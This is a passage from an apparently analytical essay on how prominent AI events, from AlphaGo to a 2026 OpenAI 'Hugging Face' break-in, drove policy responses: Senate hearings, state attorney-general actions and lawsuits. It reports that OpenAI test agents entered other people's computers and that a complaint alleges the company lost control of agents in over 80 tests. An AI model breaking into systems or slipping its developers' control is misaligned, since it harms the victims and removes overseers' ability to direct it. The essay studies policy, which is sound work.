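Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, connected the break-in to the much older argument about existential risk, citing recent warnings when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, he suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reported that a nonprofit had sued OpenAI the day before, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission.

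The attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that OpenAI had deceived the public about safety and that its practices were a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, but had told the public about only 27.

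OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint centres on the break-in, so we know what prompted the lawsuit. No comparable evidence connects the decision to hold the White House workshops of 2016 with AlphaGo.

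### Displays of skill and harmful incidents

AlphaGo, ChatGPT and Mythos were displays of skill, while the break-in was an incident with a victim. But the US government took its most forceful measure of 2026, the June directive, more than a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the only known reason for it was a possible misuse. The Trump administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so fear of the model may not have been the only motive.

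The two kinds of event seem to prompt different officials to act. A president or a central banker can act on a forecast. Prosecutors and courts usually need something to have happened, and Hawley's rule that developers pay for damage applies only once there is some. The break-in gave them a case, and because a break-in is easy to condemn, it drew in both parties and states as different as Texas and California, largely regardless of how much damage it did.

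The response to a public AI demonstration depends heavily on the kind of skill it shows. Bank regulators could worry about a program that breaks into web browsers without a theory of superintelligence, because they already required banks to hold capital against losses from cyberattacks. AlphaGo posed no danger that was familiar to them.

### Visibility, proposals and the limits of seven cases

Publicity for an AI result can be enough to produce some kind of policy. President Park announced a trillion won for AI without help from Oxford, since her own officials had plans ready. Deep Blue and Watson were also famous but led to no policy on catastrophic risk, and such policy followed ChatGPT only after well-connected people had asked for it. These cases fit the idea that a famous event gives an opportunity to any group, whether an industry ministry or an AI-risk group, that has a proposal and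 someone to present it.

But seven cases can't prove this. The number of people in AI-risk groups rises from the top of the table to the bottom, and so do the abilities of AI systems, the money companies make from them and the number of officials who understand them. Any of these could explain why governments did more after ChatGPT than after Watson. The most useful comparison is missing: a famous and surprising result from a general-purpose system at a time when no organised group had proposals about AI risk. If governments had acted on catastrophic risk in such a case, that would suggest the groups were unnecessary.

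Earlier cases also affected later ones. British officials could test Mythos because of what their government had set up after ChatGPT, and when senators questioned OpenAI in September, they had already been hearing about Mythos for months. The last three cases are therefore closer to one long episode than to three independent trials. The choice of cases also affects the comparison, because these results are well known partly for what followed them. A longer list would include results that impressed people briefly and changed nothing.

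### 2016 without AlphaGo

Without AlphaGo, another program would probably still have beaten a Go champion, because rival teams were already improving quickly. Those teams had much smaller budgets, so they might have needed a few more years, and each step would have been less startling. The realistic comparison is therefore between AlphaGo's win and a later one that would have attracted less attention.

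If AlphaGo had received less publicity, the AI-risk groups as a whole would probably have changed little at first. Their policy funding began in 2015, after the obscure AlexNet and before the famous AlphaGo, and the equally famous Watson had led to none. This is hard to explain if publicity drove the groups. The effect would have been larger in Korea, where the AI funding announcement would have come later and probably been smaller. The effect in China is harder to judge.

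Without AlphaGo, ChatGPT would very likely have arrived at about the same time, since language models did not depend on Go programs. AlphaGo's largest effect on policy about catastrophic risk may have been on who was ready when ChatGPT was released. In 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and co-authors argued for regulating "frontier AI", meaning only the most capable and potentially dangerous models. The term spread quickly, and the British government renamed its taskforce after it. Ritchie and colleagues, who include Anderljung, have an obvious interest in this part of the story, but the renaming is publicly documented.

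Without AlphaGo, Dafoe might have started several years later, and GovAI might have been smaller or less experienced when ministers began asking for advice. But FHI could have hired someone else, and by 2023 the heads of three AI companies were able to see the prime minister without GovAI's help.
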